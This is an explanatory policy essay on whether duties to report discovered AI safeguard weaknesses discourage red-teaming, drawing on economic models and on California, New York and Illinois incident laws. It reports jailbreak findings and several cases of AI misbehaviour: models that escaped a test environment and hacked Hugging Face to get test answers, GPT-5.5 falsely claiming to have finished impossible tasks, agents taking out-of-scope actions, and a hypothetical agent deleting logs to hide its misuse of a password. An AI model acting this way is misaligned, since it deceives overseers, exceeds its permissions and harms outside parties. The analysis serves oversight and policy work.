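# Whether mandatory reporting of discovered safeguard weaknesses discourages internal red-teaming

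## What is the worry about reporting weaknesses that a developer finds itself?

Mandatory reporting of safeguard weaknesses requires AI developers to tell a public authority about defects in the measures they use to keep their systems from causing harm. Nuclear plants, airlines and makers of medical devices have had similar duties for decades. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have recently passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents, and some policy researchers want lawmakers to broaden these requirements.

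The worry is about rules that require a company to report a weakness once its own staff find it. Looking for weaknesses already takes time and money, and under such a rule each one found also brings paperwork, questions from the regulator, and perhaps a lawsuit or bad publicity. A company can avoid these consequences by searching less. If many companies did so, the regulator would know less than it did before the rule, and safeguards would get worse because companies can't fix weaknesses they haven't found.

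Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal obligation to disclose test results "may deter some developers from conducting rigorous safety tests in the first place." They gave this concern one sentence, offered no evidence for it, and listed it beside other hurdles, such as leaks of trade secrets and damage to a developer's reputation. Arnold and Llerena (2026) made a narrower argument in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. If the duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for what the assessment must include, a company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it badly. On this account, a minimum standard for the assessment would ease the problem.

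### Safeguards, red teams and silent failures

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run a misuse classifier, which is a separate program that scans conversations and blocks harmful ones, and a monitor that tracks what the model does when it acts on its own. They limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users.

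In red-teaming, staff or hired outsiders try to make a system or its safeguards fail before someone else does. Much of this work is searching for jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get a model to help with something its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each.

Some of the faults that red teams look for are silent failures, in which a safeguard has stopped working, or never worked, and no visible event shows it. A classifier raises no alert when it misses a dangerous request or when it reads a harmless one, so a developer can learn how many it misses only by measuring. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) reports that its misuse monitors caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in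 a deliberately difficult test set. Live traffic is easier, so these figures do not give the everyday miss rate. OpenAI could count the misses only because it already knew the correct answers for the test cases, which nobody knows for live traffic.

A developer's own staff are often the best placed to find such faults, and sometimes the only people who can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal testers who could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the internal policies that its safeguards enforce. Outside users see neither. With this access the testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write software exploits, and OpenAI then put mitigations in place. Four private firms, using a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity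 criteria. The results are only roughly comparable, because the firms' count excluded less severe jailbreaks. Outsiders with good access do find jailbreaks, often quickly, but only people with the company's logs could see that a monitor had stopped working on part of the traffic.

### Harm, event, discovery

A reporting trigger is what starts a duty to report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) order the possible triggers by how close they are to harm. The first is a hazard, a flawed condition inside a system. Once the system interacts with the outside world, the hazard becomes a situation in which something could go wrong. Next come a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event, which caused harm.

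Lawmakers can choose what triggers the duty to report. A harm trigger applies when somebody gets hurt or loses money. An event trigger applies when an incident occurs, such as someone stealing a copy of a model, even if nobody is harmed. A discovery trigger applies when somebody at the company learns that a safeguard is weak, even if no incident has occurred.

Under a harm trigger, a company that doubles its testing can expect to file fewer reports, because it fixes more faults before they hurt anyone. It also gains little by ignoring harm, since victims, police and journalists may discover it anyway.

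An event trigger works in much the same way. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own models, which had escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. According to Arnold and Llerena, the models were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed this attack itself, but other events leave traces only in the developer's logs, so an event trigger depends somewhat on how closely the developer reads them.

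If discovering a weakness triggers the duty to report it, a company that tests more should expect to have more to report, and can avoid the duty by not testing at all. No other trigger ties the duty so directly to how much a company tests.

### How often red teams succeed

Red teams find weaknesses nearly all the time, so the reporting threshold matters. This threshold is how serious a harm, event or weakness must be before a company has to report it. Testers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

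Getting past safeguards now takes more effort, though progress has been uneven. The institute's experts timed how long they needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes with a technique that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. On one model, the experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes to find one for another kind of forbidden request. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defenses.

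The pattern continued into 2026. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.5 that the institute had needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final setup because of a configuration problem in the version it received. For GPT-6 Astra, the company wrote that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and that it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

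If a law required a report for any weakness at all, practically every developer that tested competently would have something to report at every release. A clean record would then be weak evidence of strong safeguards, because it might only mean that the red team stopped early.

### Three ways to respond

A company that would rather not report has three courses open to it.

Reduced search means testing less, or less hard, because the company would have to report what it found. The AI Security Institute's experts needed more than seven hours to jailbreak one model. If its developer had given a red team only three hours, the team could have truthfully recorded that it found no universal jailbreak, and an inspector would have found nothing missing from the files.

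Reclassification means describing or defining a finding so that it falls below the reporting threshold. If a law covers universal jailbreaks, for example, a company might file one that works on eight of ten kinds of forbidden request as a partial gap in coverage. Carmakers have done something similar. Wei and Heim recount that when American rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the problems were defects or that they affected safety. One of them later recalled its vehicles for the same faults. Any developer needs some way of grading severity, and OpenAI's seems reasonable. It considers how much forbidden behavior a jailbreak unlocks, then how much the jailbreak degrades the model's abilities. But if the duty to report depended on such a grade, a company could report fewer findings by raising the threshold.

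Concealment means finding a reportable weakness and not reporting it. For example, an engineer might notice that a classifier has never worked on requests in one language, and her manager might tell her to fix it and delete the ticket. This is the crudest response and the easiest to punish, because it breaks the law outright and leaves witnesses. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal sanctions for misreporting and independent auditors to catch it. Neither does much when a developer searches less, because there is no finding to uncover.

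Developers have their own reasons to look for weaknesses, such as wanting to find them before attackers do. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated red-teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, counting only the computing for the model under attack. A reporting duty is unlikely to stop work on that scale. The worry is that it may discourage developers from continuing once they have found the easy weaknesses and must decide whether another week of testing is worth paying for. A simple cost-benefit model could be used to estimate how burdensome a report must be to change that decision.

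### Five specimen findings

The argument is easier to judge against particular cases. The five below are invented, but each resembles something that testers have documented.

1. A patched jailbreak. Staff find a jailbreak in a model before release and close it, as OpenAI's testers did with Astra. No member of the public ever had access to the flawed version.
2. A biology jailbreak in a released model. Staff discover a technique that defeats the safeguard against biological misuse on nearly any request. Customers are using the model at the time, and the company knows of no one who has exploited the flaw.
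3. A monitor outage. A misuse monitor was off for three weeks on part of the traffic. The company knows of no misuse in that period, though the monitor is what would have spotted it.
4. A staged deception. A model deceives its overseers in a test that researchers built to elicit deception. When the evaluation firm Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model claimed to have finished it in 29% of attempts, against 7% for GPT-5.4. What a contrived test implies about ordinary use is open to argument.
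5. An escaped agent. An agent in an internal test reaches an outside company's systems. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) carried news of two outside testing organizations whose test agents had tried to compromise third-party systems and sometimes succeeded. One was the AI Security Institute, which counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them from a single sustained effort by one agent.

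A harm trigger would cover none of these cases, except perhaps the escaped agent if the outside company suffered real damage. An event trigger would cover the escaped agent, and also the monitor outage if lawmakers counted an outage as an event. A discovery trigger with a low threshold would cover all five, including the patched jailbreak. The company would then have to report the jailbreak even though it had done what everyone wants by finding and fixing it.

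### What reporting is for

The case for mandatory reporting starts with the biology jailbreak. Until the company fixes it, people outside the company face a risk they cannot see, and the company alone decides whether to keep selling the model, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. If the company had to report the jailbreak, government specialists could run their own tests or ask for stronger measures. Arnold and Llerena object to laws that require reports only after mass injury or enormous losses, because by then the government and the public already know.

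Other developers could also benefit from reports. The AI Security Institute's 10-minute success relied on a publicly available technique, which suggests that defenders do not always learn of known attacks or do not act on them in time. Kolt and colleagues propose an exchange in which developers that contribute safety information receive it from the others, while details of model design go only to government. A company that learned of a rival's biology jailbreak could test it on its own model the same day.

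A regulator that waits for harm before requiring reports also loses evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody yet knows whether AI failures follow a similar pattern, but if they do, most of the lessons would come from incidents that a harm-based reporting rule would miss.

Reporting might even make developers more careful. Kolt and colleagues, who raised the worry that reporting could deter testing, also argue that a duty to report evaluation results could discourage companies from rushing ahead at the expense of safety. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where firms had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the firms took fewer risks. However, a firm cannot prevent a breach by declining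 to look for it, so the finding supports reporting in general more than it supports a duty triggered by discovering a weakness.

Leaving disclosure voluntary also discourages it. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A mandate would extend that scrutiny to every company that knows of a weakness, but a company that had deliberately avoided finding out would still escape it.

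## When does a duty to report make looking not worthwhile?

A developer deciding whether to pay for a search has to estimate how likely a flaw is, how likely its testers are to find it, and what the flaw would cost the company if nobody found it. A duty to report adds another cost, and whether that changes the decision depends on the other numbers. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical figures.

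### A worked example

Suppose that a safeguard has a serious flaw with probability 0.4. A search costs $1m and, if the flaw exists, finds it with probability 0.8. A developer that pays for the search therefore has a 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 chance of finding a flaw.

A flaw that nobody finds has a 10% chance of causing an incident, and an incident costs the developer $50m in lost customers, lawsuits and repairs, so an unfound flaw costs it $5m on average. A flaw that the search finds costs $1m to fix, plus R, the cost of reporting it. We assume for now that the fix works, that the developer reports everything it finds, and that it cares only about its average costs.

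Each finding saves the developer 5 − 1 − R. The value of searching, in millions of dollars, is therefore:

0.32 × (5 − 1 − R) − 1

If reports are free, this comes to 0.28, so the search is worth $280,000 more than it costs. Each extra $1m in the cost of a report lowers that value by $320,000, because the developer pays for a report only when it finds something. The value reaches zero when R is 0.875, so if a report costs more than $875,000, the developer does better not to look.

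The margin is thin because roughly two in three searches find nothing. At $1m per search and a 32% chance of success, the developer spends an average of $3.125m ($1m ÷ 0.32) for each flaw it finds. Finding a flaw saves $4m before the cost of reporting it, so searching is worthwhile only if reporting costs less than the remaining $0.875m.

If R is instead $2m, the developer skips the search, and the chance of an incident rises from 0.8% to 4% because any existing flaw ships with the product. The regulator receives no reports, just as it would if the safeguard were sound.

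### What a report costs

Staff time spent on paperwork and answering the regulator is the obvious part of R, but for a large company it is probably the smallest part.

Fines can be much larger. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how an expensive internal review at the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, found that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado's health department then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1m in fines for a violation it would never otherwise have learned of. In the worked example, a fine of that size would be enough on its own to stop the search.

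A report can also help people who sue the company. Pfaff and Sanchirico quote business lawyers who feared that an internal audit would give regulators and private opponents a paper trail leading to cleanup costs, fines and even criminal charges. Many criminal rules also treat a firm more harshly if it knew about a harm and left it alone. Suppose one fix in ten fails, the flaw then causes an incident with the usual probability of 0.1, and a court adds $20m because the developer knew. This adds $200,000 to the average cost of every finding.

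How much a report hurts a company's reputation depends on who can read it. A confidential filing may do almost no harm, but journalists can write about a public one and competitors can cite it when selling to customers. The damage is probably worst for the first few companies to file, before anyone knows how many weaknesses are normal.

A report can also cost the developer sales by delaying a release, if the regulator can hold it up while studying the report or the company's lawyers insist on waiting. For an AI model that would earn $1m a day, one day's delay costs more than the $875,000 limit. Delay may well be the largest part of R for a developer racing its competitors, and the hardest for a lawmaker to see, because it doesn't appear in the reporting rule.

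R excludes burdens that fall on the developer whether or not it finds anything. A compliance office or an annual form required of every company gives a developer no reason to avoid finding weaknesses. Some benefits of reporting could lower R, such as the safety information that contributors would receive from the exchange Kolt and colleagues propose.

### Where the limit moves

Suppose a law imposes a $20m penalty for every incident, regardless of what the developer knew. An unfound flaw now costs the developer 0.1 × 70 = $7m on average, and the limit on R rises from $0.875m to $2.875m. The developer will accept a costlier report because leaving a flaw unfound has become more expensive. The penalty has this effect only if somebody can trace the incident to the developer and the developer can pay.

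The chance of an incident matters even more. The table keeps the original $50m loss and changes only that chance.

| Chance that an unfound flaw causes an incident | Average cost of the flaw to the developer | Highest R at which searching pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1m | None, even if reports are free |
| 8% | $4m | None, even if reports are free |
| 9% | $4.5m | $0.375m |
| 10% | $5m | $0.875m |
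| 15% | $7.5m | $3.375m |
| 20% | $10m | $5.875m |

At 2%, an unfound flaw costs the developer no more than the fix would, so it has no reason to spend $1m looking. Silent failures often belong in this part of the table. If a misuse monitor is off for three weeks, someone may use the AI model to plan a fraud in that time, and neither the victim nor the police may ever connect the fraud to the outage. Such flaws cost the developer so little that it doesn't search for them, and abolishing the reporting duty would not change that.

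If reports are free, searching becomes worthwhile at an incident chance of 8.25%. If a report costs $500,000, that threshold rises to 9.25%, so in this example the duty stops the search only for flaws with an incident chance between those two figures. A $5m report would widen the range from one percentage point to ten. Whether reduced search is a serious worry therefore depends on R, the cost of a report.

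If an incident does $500m of damage in all, an unfound flaw with a 2% chance of causing one costs society $10m on average, and a search is worth $1.88m more to society than it costs. The developer won't pay for the search because most of the damage falls on other people. If the law made the developer pay the whole $500m, it would search even if a report cost as much as $5.875m.

The share of safeguards with a serious flaw may be higher than the assumed 40%, since the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. If every safeguard has such a flaw, the developer spends less for each finding, and the limit on R rises to $2.75m. But if other jailbreaks remain after every fix, each fix is worth less. If a fix only halves the chance of an incident, the limit falls to $250,000.

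Developers also usually choose how much to search, not just whether to search. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a flaw exists, and each week of testing has a 50% chance of finding it if earlier weeks missed it. The first week then has a 20% chance of producing a finding, the second 10% and the third 5%. The developer books testers in advance at $250,000 a week, and a finding saves it $4m before any reporting costs. If reports are free, the three weeks are worth $800,000, $400,000 and $200,000, so the developer books two. If a report costs $2m, the second week is worth only $200,000, so the developer books one. The chance of catching a flaw that exists drops from 75% to 50%.

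### Hiding the finding instead

So far the developer has reported everything it found. Suppose instead that it can hide a finding, with a 5% chance of being caught and fined $10m. Hiding then costs $0.5m on average, so the developer hides the finding if a report costs more than that. It keeps searching because $0.5m is below the $0.875m limit. With R at $2m, it tests as before, fixes what it finds and tells nobody. The public is safer than if the developer had stopped looking, but the regulator learns nothing and other developers with the same flaw get no warning.

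A company might reclassify a finding to avoid an even smaller reporting cost, because regulators would struggle to prove that an engineer who graded a jailbreak as moderate should have graded it as severe. If relabeling leads to the $10m fine only 1% of the time, it becomes the cheapest option once a report costs more than $100,000.

The comparison between R and the average fine for silence comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In their theory, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority inspects some of them at random. Offenders who confess pay a fixed penalty, while those who stay silent pay a larger one if an inspector catches them. An offender confesses if the fixed penalty is no more than the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of an inspection. If the authority sets the fixed penalty exactly at that level,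 people commit the same number of harmful acts as before, and the authority saves money because it need not inspect those who confess.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule and the authority inspects 10% of firms. Without self-reporting, it makes 100 inspections. If the 100 offenders report themselves, it can inspect 10% of the other 900 and make only 90. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a certain, moderate sum instead of risking a large one.

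Real offenders often don't confess, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons. The discount for confessing may be too small. Some people underestimate the penalty or don't realize they have broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. Others have good reason to think they won't be caught. A developer can usually expect this with silent failures, so it will be better off reporting them only if reporting does it very little harm or the fine for hiding them is very large.

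The theory recommends that the authority set the fine for failing to report as high as it can, because a high fine reduces the need for inspections. But the theory assumes that offenders already know what they did, whereas a developer has to pay for red-teaming to find weaknesses in its safeguards.

Suppose the fine for concealment in the worked example doubles to $20m, so that hiding a finding costs $1m on average. If a report costs $0.7m, a developer that would have hidden the finding now reports it, as intended. If a report costs $2m, the developer would still rather hide the finding than report it, but hiding now costs more than $0.875m. It therefore stops searching, and the flaws it used to fix in secret remain. This happens once the fine exceeds $17.5m. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to punish misreporting would therefore work best alongside measures that make reports cheap.

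*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* treats the seller of an asset in much the same way. A seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability by disclosing whatever he learns or by making it less likely that he learns anything, so one version of the model lets his chance of being informed vary.

### Sellers who would rather not know

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) uses a model of sellers and buyers to show how a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Sellers in the model can test their products for free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller tested its product and got bad results, so sellers test and reveal what they find. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers assume that a silent seller has not tested, because it would have had to reveal any result. A seller can then stay silent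 without arousing suspicion, so sellers would decline to test only under the mandatory rule.

Testing an AI system costs money, which changes the analysis. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that face different costs of learning how harmful their products are. Buyers cannot observe the harm, the cost, or whether a firm has tested. Under a voluntary rule, a firm reveals a good result and stays silent about a bad one. Buyers are only somewhat wary of silent firms because many of them never tested, so a firm with a bad result can pass as untested.

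An example with made-up numbers illustrates the size of the effect. A firm can sell 10 − p − h units, where p is the price in dollars and h is the harm, in dollars, that buyers expect from each unit. Production costs nothing, so the firm's maximum profit is (10 − h)²/4 dollars. The true harm per unit is equally likely to be $2 or $6.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $16 if the harm is low and $4 if it is high, or $10 on average. A firm that does not test faces buyers who expect a harm of $4 and earns $9, so a test is worth $1 to a firm.

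Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and two-thirds of firms test. Half of those get bad news and keep quiet, so half of the silent firms know their product is bad and the other half never looked. Buyers expect $5 of harm from a silent firm's product, and each silent firm earns $6.25. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning $16 or $6.25, while a firm that doesn't test is certain to earn $6.25. The test is now worth almost $4.90 to the firm. Part of the increase comes from the freedom to hide bad news, and the rest comes from buyers suspecting untested firms of hiding it.

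The same test is worth $2 to society. With these numbers, firms test too little under a mandatory rule and too much under a voluntary one. Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule can be better overall, but they could not give a simple condition for telling which. Mandatory disclosure is better for any given amount of information that firms have. A voluntary rule can be better only if it leads firms to learn more, and the benefit comes from the good news they then reveal.

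They found one case in which the choice between the rules makes no difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product does, even if it was careful. Buyers know they will be compensated, so news of a bad test result doesn't change how much they are willing to pay, and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. The result still affects sales, because the firm raises its price to cover the compensation it expects to pay. Under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, a careful firm isn't liable and the trade-off returns.

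*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), which Polinsky and Shavell later built on, separates information that can raise the value of a thing from mere foreknowledge. A house owner who learns about termites can call an exterminator, but one who learns that a road will soon run past the garden can only adjust the price. Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. On this view, some of the searching that a duty discourages is no loss. Buyers, however, may not pay for information that is useful to society unless they are free to keep quiet about it.

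Later theory qualifies this conclusion. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, the case for mandatory disclosure weakens when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, and a voluntary rule can then do better. AI developers are in that position because they trained the system. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* adds that a party without full bargaining power may learn too little even if it is free to keep quiet. In the worked example, the developer also learns too little when free to keep quiet if the chance of an incident is 2%, though for a different reason.

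These theories mostly show the direction of the effect, because AI safeguards differ from the products they describe in important ways. In Polinsky and Shavell's theory, a firm cannot make its product safer after testing it, so testing only helps buyers decide whether to buy. A developer that finds a jailbreak can often fix it, which gives it a reason to look that the theory leaves out. The harm also falls on people other than the buyers. If a jailbreak helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the victims are not the developer's customers, so those customers have less reason to pay for a safer system. That weakens the pressure on firms that stay silent, and strict liability would help only if it covered harm to strangers.

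### When looking makes a company easier to punish

American law generally holds a company liable for crimes that its employees commit on the job, even if they ignored company policy. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, examined how this affects a company's incentive to monitor its staff, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the argument. Monitoring lowers a company's fines by deterring some crimes, but it also raises them by creating evidence of the crimes it fails to deter.

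Suppose that employees commit ten frauds a year, that the government detects one in ten, and that each detected fraud costs the company $1m. The company expects to pay $1m a year. A monitoring program deters two of the frauds, but its records raise the government's chance of detecting each of the others to 30%. The company now expects to pay 8 × 0.3 × $1m = $2.4m a year, which is $1.4m more than before, not counting the cost of the program.

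Arlen and Kraakman distinguish this sort of policing from measures that prevent misconduct without affecting whether anyone detects it, such as tighter security at a warehouse that stores painkillers. Strict liability works well for these preventive measures. The closest parallel among AI safeguards is a limit on who can use a risky feature, and a reporting duty does not discourage such limits. Red-teaming and reading logs are more like policing, since they produce the evidence that triggers a report.

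The perverse effect fades when the company would face liability anyway. In the worked example, suppose that an outside researcher has an even chance of discovering any flaw the developer missed, and that the developer then pays the cost of a report as well. When a flaw exists, not looking now saves the developer only half of R on average, so the limit doubles to $1.75m. A developer therefore has little reason to avoid looking for a jailbreak that any user might stumble on, and the most reason to avoid looking for a failure that only shows up in its own logs.

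Pfaff and Sanchirico turned this into a theory of environmental self-audits. In their model, a firm does not know what harm it is doing until it pays for an investigation, and only then can it decide whether to fix the problem. The regulator may catch the firm either way, but is more likely to if the firm has investigated, because the investigation leaves documents to find and employees who might talk.

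Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of catching a $1m harm if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at $3.33m so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay $1m, the full harm. A firm that hasn't investigated then expects to pay only $500,000. If an investigation costs $200,000 and a fix costs $400,000, spending the $600,000 to avoid $1m of harm would be worthwhile for society. But the firm would avoid only $500,000 in expected fines, so it doesn't investigate.

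The firm has a further reason not to investigate if some harms are too expensive to fix. If the fix would cost $2m, investigating only doubles the average fine, to $1m. Industry complained about this part of the problem, and a negligence rule, under which firms pay nothing for harms that are not worth fixing, solves it. The rule does not solve the problem of the undervalued fix, which also matters.

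Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal solution is a higher fine for firms that did not investigate. In the example it would be $6.67m, so that a firm expects to pay $1m in fines whether or not it has looked. The firm then investigates whenever society would want it to. But regulators seldom know how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose basing the fine on something regulators can see.

The regulator could base the penalty on how it caught the firm. Suppose it has a revealing document in 70% of the cases where it catches a firm that investigated, but in only 20% of the cases where it catches one that didn't. It could then charge one and a third times the harm when there was a document and eight times the harm when there wasn't. (The article prints the first figure as one-third, but its calculations only work with one and a third.) Similarly, an AI regulator that discovered a flaw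 by reading a developer's red-team files would have evidence that the developer had looked for flaws, and could penalize it less.

Regulators could also reduce the fine for firms that disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico worried that firms would then report their milder problems to distract the regulator from the serious ones, which resembles reclassification. Their remaining proposal is an extra penalty for any harm that the firm would have chosen to prevent had it known about the problem. This would punish firms for not knowing about problems that are obvious and cheap to fix. For instance, a developer whose classifier had never worked in one language would pay more, because a simple test would have revealed the failure and the fix would have been worth making. To set the penalty, the regulator would need to know roughly what such fixes cost.

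### Engineers, customers and whistleblowers

All these calculations treat a company as a single person who cares only about money. Many red-teamers see finding problems as their job and would be embarrassed to miss one. They probably don't think about R, but their managers, who set the budget and the release date, might. Professional pride therefore probably protects the quality of a search more than its length, and it would do little to stop managers from ending the work after a week.

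Customers can also make testing worthwhile. Suppose some business customers, worth $500,000 in profit, buy only from developers that can show a recent red-team report. Testing then brings in money whether or not it finds anything, and the limit on R rises from $0.875m to about $2.4m. But a customer who asks only whether testing took place will not notice if it was brief. Customers who ask how many hours the testers spent and what access they had give the developer a better reason to keep testing.

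Staff who would speak up make concealment riskier. If they raise the chance of exposure from 5% to 20%, hiding a finding costs $2m on average, so a developer that already has one will report it if reporting costs $1.5m. A manager who considers only expected cost would foresee this and cancel the search, because $1.5m is more than the $0.875m limit. Employees can prevent that only if they are also willing to speak up about the canceled search. Their complaint would be weaker than one about a hidden finding, because ending a test early breaks no law unless a rule sets how much testing a developer must do.

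## Which findings must AI developers report today?

Three American states and the European Union have laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents, but none of these laws lists a weak safeguard as an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026) dates the rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, to March 27, 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

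The state laws share most of their wording. They apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500m in the previous year.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Each state requires a report when a "critical safety incident" occurs. The term covers the same four things in all three laws:

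1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

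A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

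Developers have to report the first three kinds of incident only if they cause harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is injured, the developer has no incident of the first kind to report. A jailbreak isn't an incident of the fourth kind either, because that requires the model to deceive its developer, and in a jailbreak the user tricks the model. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons could well be a catastrophic risk under the statutory definition, which includes risks that haven't led to harm. But the developer has to report only the harm that results, so it can know about the risk for months without having to report it.

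Only the fourth kind can occur without harm. Suppose a company's coding agent uses a password without permission, then deletes log entries to hide this from its overseers. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, and it happened during ordinary work, but the company must still decide whether it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It probably doesn't if the agent was tidying a payroll script, but it might if the agent was working on the system that guards the model's weights. The laws set no baseline for measuring the increase, and the developer makes the first judgment itself, so it has plenty of room to reclassify a finding.

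### Why the exception for evaluations matters

The California Legislature excluded deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" from the incidents developers must report, and New York and Illinois adopted the same words. Without this exception, a developer that tested its models for deception might have had to report each case it found.

In the exception, "this behavior" seems to mean deceiving the developer to get around its controls, so the exception probably doesn't apply if a model fools its monitors during a test of its coding skill. A developer could respond by writing into every test plan that the test may also elicit deception. None of the three laws requires developers to record a test's purpose in advance, so a regulator might struggle to show that this statement was false.

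The exception also does not cover deception that staff notice while reading logs of models' ordinary work. Mandatory reporting could therefore still discourage developers from looking for deception, though this concern applies more to monitoring than to red-teaming.

### The Hugging Face test case

Arnold and Llerena applied the four definitions to the Hugging Face break-in. Because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, it could qualify only as a deception incident.

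Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's models might have deceived the company, since the models got past its restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But the models may have just been using every means available to solve the task, and public accounts in July 2026 did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evaluation exception probably did not apply, because Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that OpenAI had designed the test with an attack on a real company in mind.

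They thought the hardest requirement to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk. The break-in was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. Better hacking skills make a model's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI models. They concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report.

A regulator could contest that last step. The models appear to have carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped the developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The point about ordinary improvements is also weaker than it seems, because a model that merely gets better at its work hasn't deceived anyone and wouldn't meet the other conditions. Still, a company may stay silent because its lawyers could defend a decision not to report.

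More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that the laws make reporting depend on whether a model was being deceptive or whether the risk has grown. A developer often can't tell until somebody investigates, and investigators need the report to get started. Arnold and Llerena would make deception or loss of control sufficient for a report, but neither would be necessary.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

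| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
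| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| First annual report on incidents due from the agency | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

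According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators negotiated a 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. Under that standard, a company can't delay a report by declining to reach a formal conclusion. If engineers have seen altered logs and the model's own notes about altering them, the 72 hours may already have started.

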